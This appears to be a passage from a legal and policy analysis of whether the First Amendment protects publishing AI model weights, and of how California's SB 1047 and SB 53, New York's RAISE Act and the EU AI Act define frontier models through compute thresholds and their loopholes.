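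Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, conclude that distributing weights is conduct. They describe weights as predominantly functional and note that security researchers treat them as valuable operational assets that thieves may steal or misuse. Value alone proves little, since a thief might also steal an unpublished novel so that people could read it, but a thief who took weights would want to run them.

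Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, divide the developer's files in the opposite way from Paradis. They think the First Amendment probably protects the training and inference algorithms, because engineers write them as text, discuss them and learn them in graduate courses. They think it probably does not protect the weights, which nobody discusses parameter by parameter. They compare an AI system to a skyscraper, whose plans carry ideas between architects, engineers and masons without making its lift shafts and foundations speech. They recognise that critics could answer that a language model's function is to produce language, so its working parts are harder to separate from its expressive ones.

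Paradis disagrees with Mark and Scher about what makes data or code expressive. Paradis looks at where the material came from, and weights came from human writing. Mark and Scher look at how people use it among themselves, and people use algorithms to explain ideas to each other but use weights to run models. Mark and Scher's approach fits *Bernstein* and *Junger* better, because the judges in those cases relied on how programmers used source code. *NetChoice* gives some support to Paradis's approach, though the case concerned posts that people could still read after the company had arranged them.

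### Scientific data, object code and interpretability research

Like model weights, the raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer is unreadable to most people, yet a ban on publishing earthquake records would look like censorship of science. Rozenshtein considers this comparison and grants that a model is, in a sense, a highly compressed version of its training data. But he argues that people use weights mainly as part of the instructions to a computer, not as a description of some underlying reality.

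That answer makes the status of a file depend on what most people do with it, but some data have two uses. A virus's genome describes the virus, and a laboratory with the right equipment can use it to make the virus. A model trained on proteins is closer to scientific data than a chatbot is, because it records patterns in nature, but it could also be more useful than a chatbot to someone who wants to design a toxin. Classifying a file as data therefore doesn't show that publishing it is safe.

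Object code is the nearest thing to weights that courts have considered. Mark and Scher read the Ninth Circuit as having refused to protect it, although Judge Fletcher's panel offered no opinion on the question. The Second Circuit was more favorable to protection in *Corley*. In a passage quoted by the Center for Democracy & Technology, it said that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would be no more incomprehensible to outsiders than a work in Sanskrit, and that the Constitution would protect it just the same. The comparison fits weights less well, because a person wrote the novel and a simple program can turn the digits back into the author's words.

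Ordinary object code has a source text that a programmer can publish to explain the idea, but weights have no equivalent. A developer can publish a paper, the architecture and the training program, but a reader could not rebuild the weights from these without the data and an enormous amount of computing. The government can point out that a restriction on weights does not restrict the human-readable science, and the developer can reply that no other document contains what the weights contain.

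Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained model do. According to the SB 1047 article in Lawfare, leading experts needed months and large computational resources just to begin interpreting a medium-sized model. If the field makes enough progress, the claim that no human can read weights will become less true. That would not make weights messages, because people can also learn from things that nobody created to communicate, as a biologist does when she studies a cell.

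The speech argument is stronger for researchers who work with weights than for the weights themselves. These researchers exchange weights, test hypotheses on them and publish the results, much as cryptographers worked with source code in the 1990s. A ban on publishing weights would hamper their work, but they make up a small part of the audience. By December 2023, people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 100 million times, according to company figures cited by the Center for Democracy & Technology. The Center also describes tens of thousands of startups and entrepreneurs using Llama 2, and large companies such as Dell and Wells Fargo starting to use open models for internal work. It offers these facts as evidence that open models are useful, but they also suggest that most downloaders want a working model and don't plan to study it.

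Judge Nelson made the same point about encryption code in his dissent in *Bernstein*, and it applies more strongly to weights, because a downloader cannot learn an idea by looking at the file. A law could partly meet the researchers' claim by letting approved laboratories examine weights that the public cannot download. That would leave out unaffiliated researchers, who would need an official's approval for their research.

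### The rights of users and listeners

The First Amendment protects people who receive speech as well as people who speak, so a restriction on weights might violate users' rights even if the weights express nothing. The Center for Democracy & Technology argues that the right to receive information applies even if neither the developer nor the machine counts as the speaker. Barthold similarly relies on Americans' right to encounter ideas regardless of their source. Mark and Scher cite the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's observation that the Supreme Court has protected even the speech of foreign propagandists and dead people, because living listeners benefit.

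In his law-review article *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib accepts that listeners have an interest but thinks it gets weaker protection. He describes the First Amendment as having a core of protected speech, surrounded by activities and tools that help people produce it, such as listening, radio waves and theatres. On his reading, if a court regards a model's output as the speech of someone without constitutional rights, the government needs only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" interest to regulate it. If the court regards the output as a tool for composing speech, the government must satisfy intermediate scrutiny.

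Rozenshtein compares models with video games. A government could not ban the sale of a game on the ground that the object code on the disc is not speech, because people need the disc to play. By the same reasoning, a limit on weights might violate users' rights as listeners if it stopped them from using a model. But hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude without downloading any weights. This argument is therefore weaker against a ban on publishing weights than against an order that cuts people off from a closed model, which is what EFF was protesting.

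Access through a company does not fully replace downloadable weights for users who need the privacy of their own machines. If a ban covered only the most capable weights, these users could still run the models already in circulation. They would still lose something, and how much would depend on how far those models lag behind the restricted ones.

### A text that teaches and a file that does the task

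A computer security textbook can explain how attackers find flaws in a program, but the reader still has to understand the explanation, find a flaw and write code that exploits it. Many readers will fail, and a thousand copies of the book might produce a handful of competent attackers. A sufficiently capable model, connected to a computer, can find and exploit the flaw for someone who understands none of this, and every copy of its weights is equally capable. The difference between knowledge and a tool is clear here because the whole task takes place inside computers.

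Whether the weights are a tool is less clear for biological weapons. A language model can explain a laboratory procedure but cannot carry it out, so the user still has to follow the instructions with real equipment. The model resembles a tutor who answers questions and corrects mistakes for as long as the student likes. This help reduces the skill the user needs, but the reduction could be large or small. Mark and Scher accept that instructions for a bioweapon would still be speech. If the user could connect the model to automated laboratory equipment, the case would be much more like the attack on a computer.

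A file can do a task by itself and still be expressive, because some tasks are expressive. A player-piano roll, which is a strip of perforated paper, works a piano without a pianist, and the result is music. A model that writes a poem also does the work itself. Fletcher worried that people would lose their free-speech rights once computers could obey spoken commands, but people now give computers orders in English, and those orders are still speech. The useful question is therefore which task the file performs, since a government may forbid people to break into a bank's network by any means but may not forbid them to write pamphlets.

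Weights are hard to sort this way because one file contains all of a model's abilities. The judge in the *Progressive* case could leave the magazine free to print the political parts of Morland's article, but a developer can't publish the part of a model that writes poems and hold back the part that attacks networks. It could filter the dangerous material out before training, but that would produce a different model. A restriction aimed at one dangerous ability therefore withholds many harmless ones too, and the people who wanted those have a fair complaint unless another model serves them nearly as well.

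### One licence under four standards

The possible restrictions NTIA listed include review and approval by a government agency before weights are released. Suppose Congress requires a licence to publish the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The agency may refuse if the model gives substantial help in making biological weapons or can break into well-defended networks without human guidance. The developer of Cedar, the invented model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, applies for a licence. Tests find that Cedar doesn't give substantial help in making biological weapons but can break into well-defended networks without human guidance, so the agency refuses.

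| Standard | What the government must show | Probable result for Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| No free-speech protection | A rational reason for the law | The refusal stands |
| Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and a rule that fits it reasonably well | The refusal stands if the evidence is good |
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and narrow tailoring | Uncertain |
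| Prior-restraint doctrine for licensing | Clear standards, a prompt decision, court review and proof from the government | The refusal fails unless Congress adds the missing safeguards |

Even without a free-speech claim, Cedar's developer could challenge the agency under ordinary administrative law. Mark and Scher think only a new act of Congress could give an agency this power, because courts are unwilling to find authority over major questions in older, vaguer statutes. They also advise Congress to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, since a developer with an entitlement can demand fair procedure. The First Amendment would become relevant again if the law targeted opinions. The Lawfare article on SB 1047, for example, accepts that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

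Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would argue that it refused the licence because of the damage Cedar can do to a network. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein made this argument for SB 1047 and expected it to succeed. Courts have accepted even preventing petty crime as a substantial interest, so preventing serious cyberattacks would easily qualify. The government need not choose the mildest rule available, and it could refuse even if nobody yet knew how to build safeguards that hold. The three lawyers compare this to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. They think courts would reject a scheme in which officials turned down every safety certificate without reading it, or deliberately set a standard that no developer could meet.

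Cedar's developer would do better to challenge the government's evidence. Under *Junger*, the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it. If a dozen models as good at breaking into networks are already free to download, withholding Cedar reduces the harm very little. *Corley* would help the government, since the defendant lost even though other copies were available. A careful agency would still test Cedar alongside the models already in circulation, so that it could show how much risk Cedar adds.

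Rozenshtein foresees an unusual case in which someone posts weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply because the act itself carries a message, as burning a flag does. He expects the government to win under intermediate scrutiny if its interest is important and unrelated to silencing the protest.

To get strict scrutiny, Cedar's developer would have to persuade the court either that weights are pure speech, as Paradis argues, or that the licence depends on the content of what Cedar writes. Mark and Scher think a court might well accept the second argument, because safety tests for language models mostly examine text. Relying on the compute threshold alone would then weaken the agency's case, because a line at 10^26 FLOP catches harmless models and misses smaller ones that are just as dangerous. The ability tests make the law narrower, because harmless models above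 the line get their licences, but the law would still miss the dangerous models below it.

The developer could also argue that the government should protect the targets rather than restrict the model. The Center for Democracy & Technology favoured this approach for biological risks and gave DNA laboratories as an example. For Cedar, it would mean repairing vulnerable networks. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly the targets can be protected, because an attacker can use a model on the day of its release, while a hospital or water company may need years to replace old software.

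Governments sometimes satisfy strict scrutiny, particularly in national-security cases. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which a group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations that the United States had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld the ban on such help without requiring proof that either organisation was about to attack the country. Mark and Scher infer that courts might also accept future and somewhat speculative harms as a reason to stop an open release. Their inference about the standard of proof is reasonable, but the teachers in *Holder* meant to help two named organisations, whereas Cedar's developer would be publishing to everyone, most of whom are harmless.

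Prior-restraint doctrine raises a separate problem. According to Mark and Scher, a law that classified AI research as secret would have to meet the usual test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. They think courts would be more lenient with a law requiring a licence to release models if it contained the four safeguards in the table. The Cedar law contains only part of the first safeguard. Its phrase "substantial help" leaves officials almost as much freedom as the encryption rules did in *Bernstein*, and it sets no deadline and does not mention courts.

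A better draft would name the tests and the scores that lead to refusal. It might give the agency 30 days to grant the licence or ask a judge to block the release, and require the judge to rule soon afterwards. The developer would have to keep the weights private in the meantime. Letting the developer publish as soon as the agency missed its deadline would suit films better than weights, because nobody could recall a released model if the agency's concerns proved right.

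The burden of proof is the hardest safeguard to apply to AI. Mark and Scher's examples of approval are aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, where a company must demonstrate safety before proceeding. *Freedman* puts the burden on the government instead. Without good evidence about Cedar, its weights would stay private under the first rule but could be released under the second. One compromise would require the developer to run the specified tests and hand over the results, and the agency to prove from those results that Cedar crosses the threshold.

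The government could avoid some of these requirements if a court found the licence content-neutral. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require the *Freedman* procedures for permits to hold large events in public parks. It still required standards precise enough for a judge to review the official's decision, and "substantial help" might be too vague even for that.

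Lawmakers have to draft before they know which standard will apply. Vagle advises them to write the protections in anyway, as do Mark and Scher, who argue that a law that assumes strong protection is less likely to end up in litigation after the regulator has started work. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, recommends similar protections because it is worried about presidential power. It wants mandatory disclosures, judicial review and access to courts in any scheme that lets the executive branch restrict a model.

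These protections slow the agency down, and a court hearing could expose test results that would help an attacker. But losing the whole law would be far worse for the government. The protections would be worth having even if courts decided that weights are not speech, because an official who can refuse a licence without giving reasons can use that power to favour one company over its rivals.

### What no court has decided

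No court has decided whether the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not ruled on whether software is speech or on the output of language models. The appeals courts' decisions on source code do not settle how to treat weights, which are numbers that no person wrote. They also do not settle whether a rule that tests for a model's dangerous abilities counts as a rule about content, or which of the *Freedman* safeguards a licence for weights would need.

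The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 brought a related dispute to court. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* (2026) reports that Legion, which builds software for lawyers, sued after it lost access. Legion is a customer of a closed model, so a judge could rule on its suit without deciding whether a developer may publish weights. A suit by a developer whom the government had forbidden to publish its own weights would raise that question most directly. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the slogan "code is speech" will not be enough. Ball wants to know which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and who outside the AI companies has the right to sue.

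## How California and the European Union define the most advanced models

Laws in California, New York and the European Union define the most advanced AI models in terms that developers can apply and officials can check. These definitions set out which developers must assess dangers, publish documents or report accidents. None of the laws bans publishing weights outright, but anyone drafting a stricter rule would probably start from their definitions. All of the definitions use training compute, and the criteria they add to it determine whether they cover more or fewer models as the technology improves.

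### Two versions of SB 1047

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 applied to "covered models". Under the version that the state senate passed in May, a model was covered if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP, or with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform at least as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, judged by commonly used benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

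In 2024 the performance test added little, because matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP took about 10^26 FLOP. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the drafters added the test so that the bill would still cover strong models once developers could train them with less compute. But the test's standard was fixed at 2024 performance, and engineers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training. The definition would therefore have covered more models every year, and eventually models that nobody considered advanced, including those of small companies and universities.

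After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the performance test in June. The amended text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) instead required a model's compute to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The May version covered models that met either of its two tests, but the June version covered only those that met both, so the second test changed from one that could only add models to one that could only exclude them.

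The cost test made no difference at first, because training with 10^26 FLOP already cost more than $100 million, but it would have raised the effective threshold as computing got cheaper. Suppose 10^26 FLOP cost exactly $100 million in 2024 and the price of computing halves every two years. The same money would buy 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and 4 × 10^26 in 2028. A model had to pass both tests, so the effective threshold in 2028 would have been 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the number in the bill. The bill also adjusted the dollar figure for inflation from 2026, which would have raised the threshold a little further.

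Two more invented models show the difference. Fir, trained in 2026 with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for about $6 million, performs as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Hazel, trained in 2028 with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for about $40 million, performs much better. The table assumes the compute figure in the final bill stays at 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
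| Fir (2026) | Covered, by performance | Not covered |
| Hazel (2028) | Covered, by compute and performance | Not covered, because it cost too little |

The final text let a state agency set a new compute figure from 2027, but only a new law could change the $100 million cost figure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) presented this limit as reassurance to small developers. The limit also meant that, in practice, the agency could only have narrowed the definition. If the agency had lowered the compute figure to 10^25 to catch models like Fir, the cost test would still have excluded them.

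### Who answers for a modified model

When a company downloads published weights and trains them further, lawmakers have to decide whether the result is a new model with a new developer. The final text of SB 1047 counted the result as a new model if the original was a covered model and the additional training took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. An earlier draft instead required more than 25 per cent of the original training compute.

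Below that threshold, the bill generally treated a modified copy as a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer kept some responsibility. Before training, the developer had to plan how to test whether derivatives could cause mass casualties or comparable harm. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm. These duties would have fallen most heavily on open-weight developers, because anyone can make a derivative from published weights without the developer's supervision. The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so open-weight developers would not have had to shut down copies held by others, which would have been impossible.

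Read literally, the bill's final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Someone who spent a few hundred dollars to remove a model's refusals would have produced neither a new covered model nor a derivative, although cheap removal of safeguards is one of the main worries about publishing weights. The legislature probably did not intend this, and no court interpreted the clause because the bill never became law.

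### The veto and the law that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

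The May version would have met part of Newsom's objection, since it covered smaller models that performed as well as large ones. It would not have covered a specialised model, such as one that excelled at designing toxins but did poorly at everything else, because the benchmarks measured general performance. His point about settings fits ordinary commercial products better than published weights. A hospital can describe how it uses a model, but a developer who publishes weights can't know where people will use them.

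Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its definition is simpler than either version of SB 1047 but still relies on size, with no cost or performance test. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm rewards success. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by relabeling the last stage of training.

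The legislature based its financial test on the company's revenue instead of the model's training cost. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer", and one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer". Falling computing prices don't weaken a revenue test the way they would have weakened SB 1047's cost test. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is, and a new company can train a very strong model with investors' money before it has many customers.

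### What SB 53 requires of an open release

SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available to others for copying or modification, so publishing a model's weights counts as deployment. The developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases the weights. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons, carrying out an attack or crime without human supervision, or escaping human control.

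A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has much less to disclose: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A company with $400 million in revenue could release the weights of the world's most capable model and comply with this part of the law on a single page. Even a large developer that found a serious danger would not need permission to release the weights. It would have to follow its own published safety framework and avoid false statements about the risk, but the act sets no level of danger at which a release must stop.

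The act is also limited after a model's weights are released. Large developers must describe how they protect "unreleased" weights from theft, which has no purpose once the weights are public. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. The developer of a closed model can look for such incidents in its own records, but an open-weight developer usually depends on the police, the press or the victims to learn how people used a downloaded copy.

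SB 53 addresses marginal risk by excluding the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer may point to a textbook or a website, but not to a rival's model that gives the same answer. SB 1047 would have allowed comparison with models too small for it to cover, and NTIA's test takes other models into account. SB 53's rule prevents each developer from excusing a release by pointing to the one before it, but it also counts some risks that withholding the model would not reduce.

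SB 53 leaves a gap for modified models. Suppose a company downloads Cedar, the model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and spends $40 million training it with another 5 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 1047 would have made the company the developer of a new covered model. Under SB 53, the modified Cedar is still a frontier model because the compute total includes the original training. But a frontier developer must itself have used enough compute to exceed the threshold, so on the most natural reading the company has no duties, and Cedar's original developer has no control over the new version.

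### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version took its main definition of a frontier model from SB 1047's final text, which required both more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in compute, so the definition would have narrowed in the same way. Under a separate test, a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, also counted as one if its own compute cost more than $5 million.

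The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) noted that California's revenue test could cover a different group of companies from New York's original test. A company with high revenue might have trained one large model, while one with less revenue might have spent heavily on several. The New York bill also exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an open-weight developer would have had to keep such a model's weights private.

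Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to SB 53. It uses California's $500 million revenue figure and relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Both states considered a conditional ban on dangerous releases but adopted disclosure requirements instead.

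### The European Union's relative definition

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and puts heavier duties on those with "systemic risk". The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold is relative, so it rises as developers produce better models.

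Officials cannot apply such a comparison from the words alone, because the article does not specify how many models are "the most advanced", which abilities count, or whether to include models that developers have built but never put on the market. Article 51 therefore adds a fixed compute threshold. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's figure.

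The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the provider may argue that its model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it doesn't present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this, including the number of parameters (another name for weights), the training data, benchmark results and the number of registered users. Fir would slightly exceed the threshold, but the Commission could have designated it even if its developer had trained it with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. California's officials cannot designate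 a model that falls below the state's threshold.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the EU's compute threshold as sufficient but not necessary for classification. "Sufficient" is slightly too strong, because a provider can try to rebut the presumption. Ash, the smallest of the original invented models, took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption covers it even after Dogwood and Elm have far surpassed it. Its provider could then argue that Ash no longer matches the most advanced models. The definition in Article 3(64) supports that argument, but the words "exceptionally" and "specific characteristics" in Article 52 suggest that a model's age might not be enough to rebut the presumption.

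### Where the European open-source exemption ends

Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts providers who publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence from these duties. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption makes sense for documentation because outsiders can examine a published model themselves.

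The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers must meet all the ordinary duties and, under Article 55, must also evaluate the model, test it against deliberate misuse, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An open-weight developer can evaluate a model before release as well as any other developer, but reducing risks after release is much harder. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but for an open-weight model, only a restriction imposed before release would achieve much.

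The Commission explained how it would apply these provisions in guidelines published in July 2025, which left the presumption at 10^25 FLOP. It advises providers to estimate their compute before starting a large training run so that they can notify the Commission early. It also interprets the open-source exemption strictly. A model does not qualify if its licence allows only research or requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, so some models that people call open source never had the exemption.

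The guidelines use a proportion for modified models, as an earlier draft of SB 1047 did. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it adds more than a third of the original training compute, which for Cedar would be 10^26 FLOP. The company that added 5 × 10^25 FLOP would not be covered, just as it would not be under SB 53, even though its additional training alone is five times the amount that raises the presumption for a new model.

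The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published the same month, gives providers a way to show compliance and contains another relative rule. Its security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Protecting a model from theft does little good if thieves can get a better one for free. But "less capable" has to cover dangerous abilities specifically, since a published model could be better on average and worse at designing toxins. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

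### How a compute threshold ages

As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability. Training a standard language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. If a better method gives the same performance from a third of the tokens, the total falls to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below California's threshold.

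Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which is a little less than a threefold fall each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed at a fourfold yearly gain in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). For a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2024, the compute needed after *n* years is 10^26 divided by 3^*n* or 4^*n*:

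| Year | Threefold fall each year (FLOP) | Fourfold fall each year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

At the threefold rate, a developer could reproduce the 2024 capability in 2026 with about a ninth of the original compute. SB 53 would not cover the resulting model, and the EU's presumption would only just cover it. At the fourfold rate, the model would be below both thresholds. Both rates are rough averages based on general performance, and the compute needed for a specific dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

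Companies also spend more on training each year, so more models cross the threshold while stronger models stay beneath it. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) raises a concern about "scope creep", the gradual spread of SB 53's duties to more developers. Newsom worried about dangerous models that were too small to be covered. Both concerns can be valid for the same threshold, and no single new number would resolve both. Raising it would exempt some of the models that worry Orrick's clients, while lowering it would cover some of those that worried Newsom.

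How much this ageing matters depends on why legislators chose the threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that 10^26 appealed to drafters, including those of President Biden's 2023 order, partly because the best models of the time had used no more than 5 × 10^25, so anything larger would be unfamiliar. If a law is meant to track unfamiliar models, it does little harm when a 2024-level model falls below the threshold in 2026, because people have had two years to study such models. But a law meant to keep a particular weapon-making ability out of circulation fails if models with that ability fall below the threshold, since the ability is just as harmful when it takes less compute to produce.

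### What compute counts miss

Even an up-to-date threshold depends on what developers have to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses distillation as its main example. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. According to the paper, V3 learned much from a stronger DeepSeek model, R1, and the reported figure left out the cost of training R1, the teacher model. A legal definition that counted costs this way would reward developers for moving most of the work into a teacher model.

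Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a developer uses for a project, including compute for teacher models, generating training data and training runs that it later abandons. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving some of this out. They would not count free public resources, because the compute that went into them may be unknown and anyone can use them.

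Open-weight releases make that exemption important. A developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again as a free public resource and count only the second half of the training. The researchers suggest closing this loophole by counting anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months. But a different company could still start from published weights, or distil a published model, and count only the compute it used itself, so each strong open release lowers the compute that the next developer has to declare.

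Distilling a closed model involves a similar gap. A company that buys millions of answers through a rival's programming interface can estimate the compute used to generate them, but its total would not include the rival's training run. New York's original distillation test addressed this gap because it was based on where the new model came from. It would have been hard to enforce, because a regulator looking at a finished model may be unable to tell whose outputs trained it.

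SB 1047's final thresholds were also open to another kind of manipulation, because a model was covered only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. Casper and colleagues observe that human-written data costs a lot of money but takes no compute, while machine-generated data costs little money but takes a lot of compute. Developers can shift between the two, and staying below one threshold is enough to escape the rules. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend covering any model that exceeds either threshold, so that a developer would have to stay below both to escape.

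Some new designs need less compute from the start. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it uses 50 billion of a trillion parameters at a time, the six-times formula gives 5 × 10^24 FLOP for training on 16.7 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the total for a model that uses all trillion parameters. The two models' performance would differ, but possibly by much less than their compute. JOLT Digest (2026) describes Griffin, a design from Google DeepMind that performed similarly to standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

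None of these definitions counts the computing done when a model is used. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better with more time or with several attempts from which the best is kept. Suppose that Birch has a 1-in-50 chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, someone who runs it fifty times has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, with no change in the training compute. The company behind a closed model can limit how long customers run it, but once the weights are public, users are limited only by their budgets.

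A law can't simply add this computing to the total, because nobody knows at release how much each user will use. An official could instead test the model with a large amount of computing, but that would be a capability test, which has its own difficulties.

Compute is still a useful measure despite these omissions. Outsiders can often check it against electricity and chip use, and a university or small company can be sure that it is exempt. Compute works well as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but badly as the only test for banning a release.

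### Who may change the number, and how quickly

If thresholds age this fast, they need regular revision, which Casper and colleagues recommend every three or six months. At the threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a quarter in three months and by two thirds in a year.

California's procedure for changing its definitions is slower, because the legislature must pass a new law. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general issue regulations adjusting the bill's definition of covered developers. According to the Assembly privacy committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators removed this power to meet opponents' concerns. The California Department of Technology must instead review the definitions every year and advise the legislature. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. Its first review is due on 1 January 2027,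 according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the definition is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute over capability tests. The department must also recommend a definition that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That aim is relative, so it points towards raising the threshold as the best models improve. In the findings at the start of SB 53, however, the legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law. By following its instructions, the department could recommend a threshold that excludes these models just as they become dangerous.

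The European Commission has more power. It can amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act. A delegated act is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Commission can also designate a single model without changing the general threshold.

American export controls on supercomputers show that a threshold can fail even when officials are able to change the number. Officials kept raising the limit in the 1990s, but the measure itself, operations per second, eventually stopped working. Buyers could link many permitted processors into one powerful system, so the rating of a single machine became a worse measure of the computing power available to them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes several years in which the controls were ineffective at best. A regulator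 who could change only the FLOP figure would have the same problem if computing at the time of use or some new training method came to matter more than training compute.

US federal agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer them and publish a final version, then wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. The process can take several months to several years. White House review adds several months for economically significant rules. If a revision takes 18 months and compute needs fall threefold a year, the new threshold will be about five times too high when it takes effect, unless the agency predicted the change. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, and the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2023. Congress can also set deadlines or shorten the procedure by law.

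Courts can cause further delay. For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves which reading is best.

A dispute about electric motors shows the difference. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided this covered motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today the court would compare the two definitions and could choose the manufacturers'.

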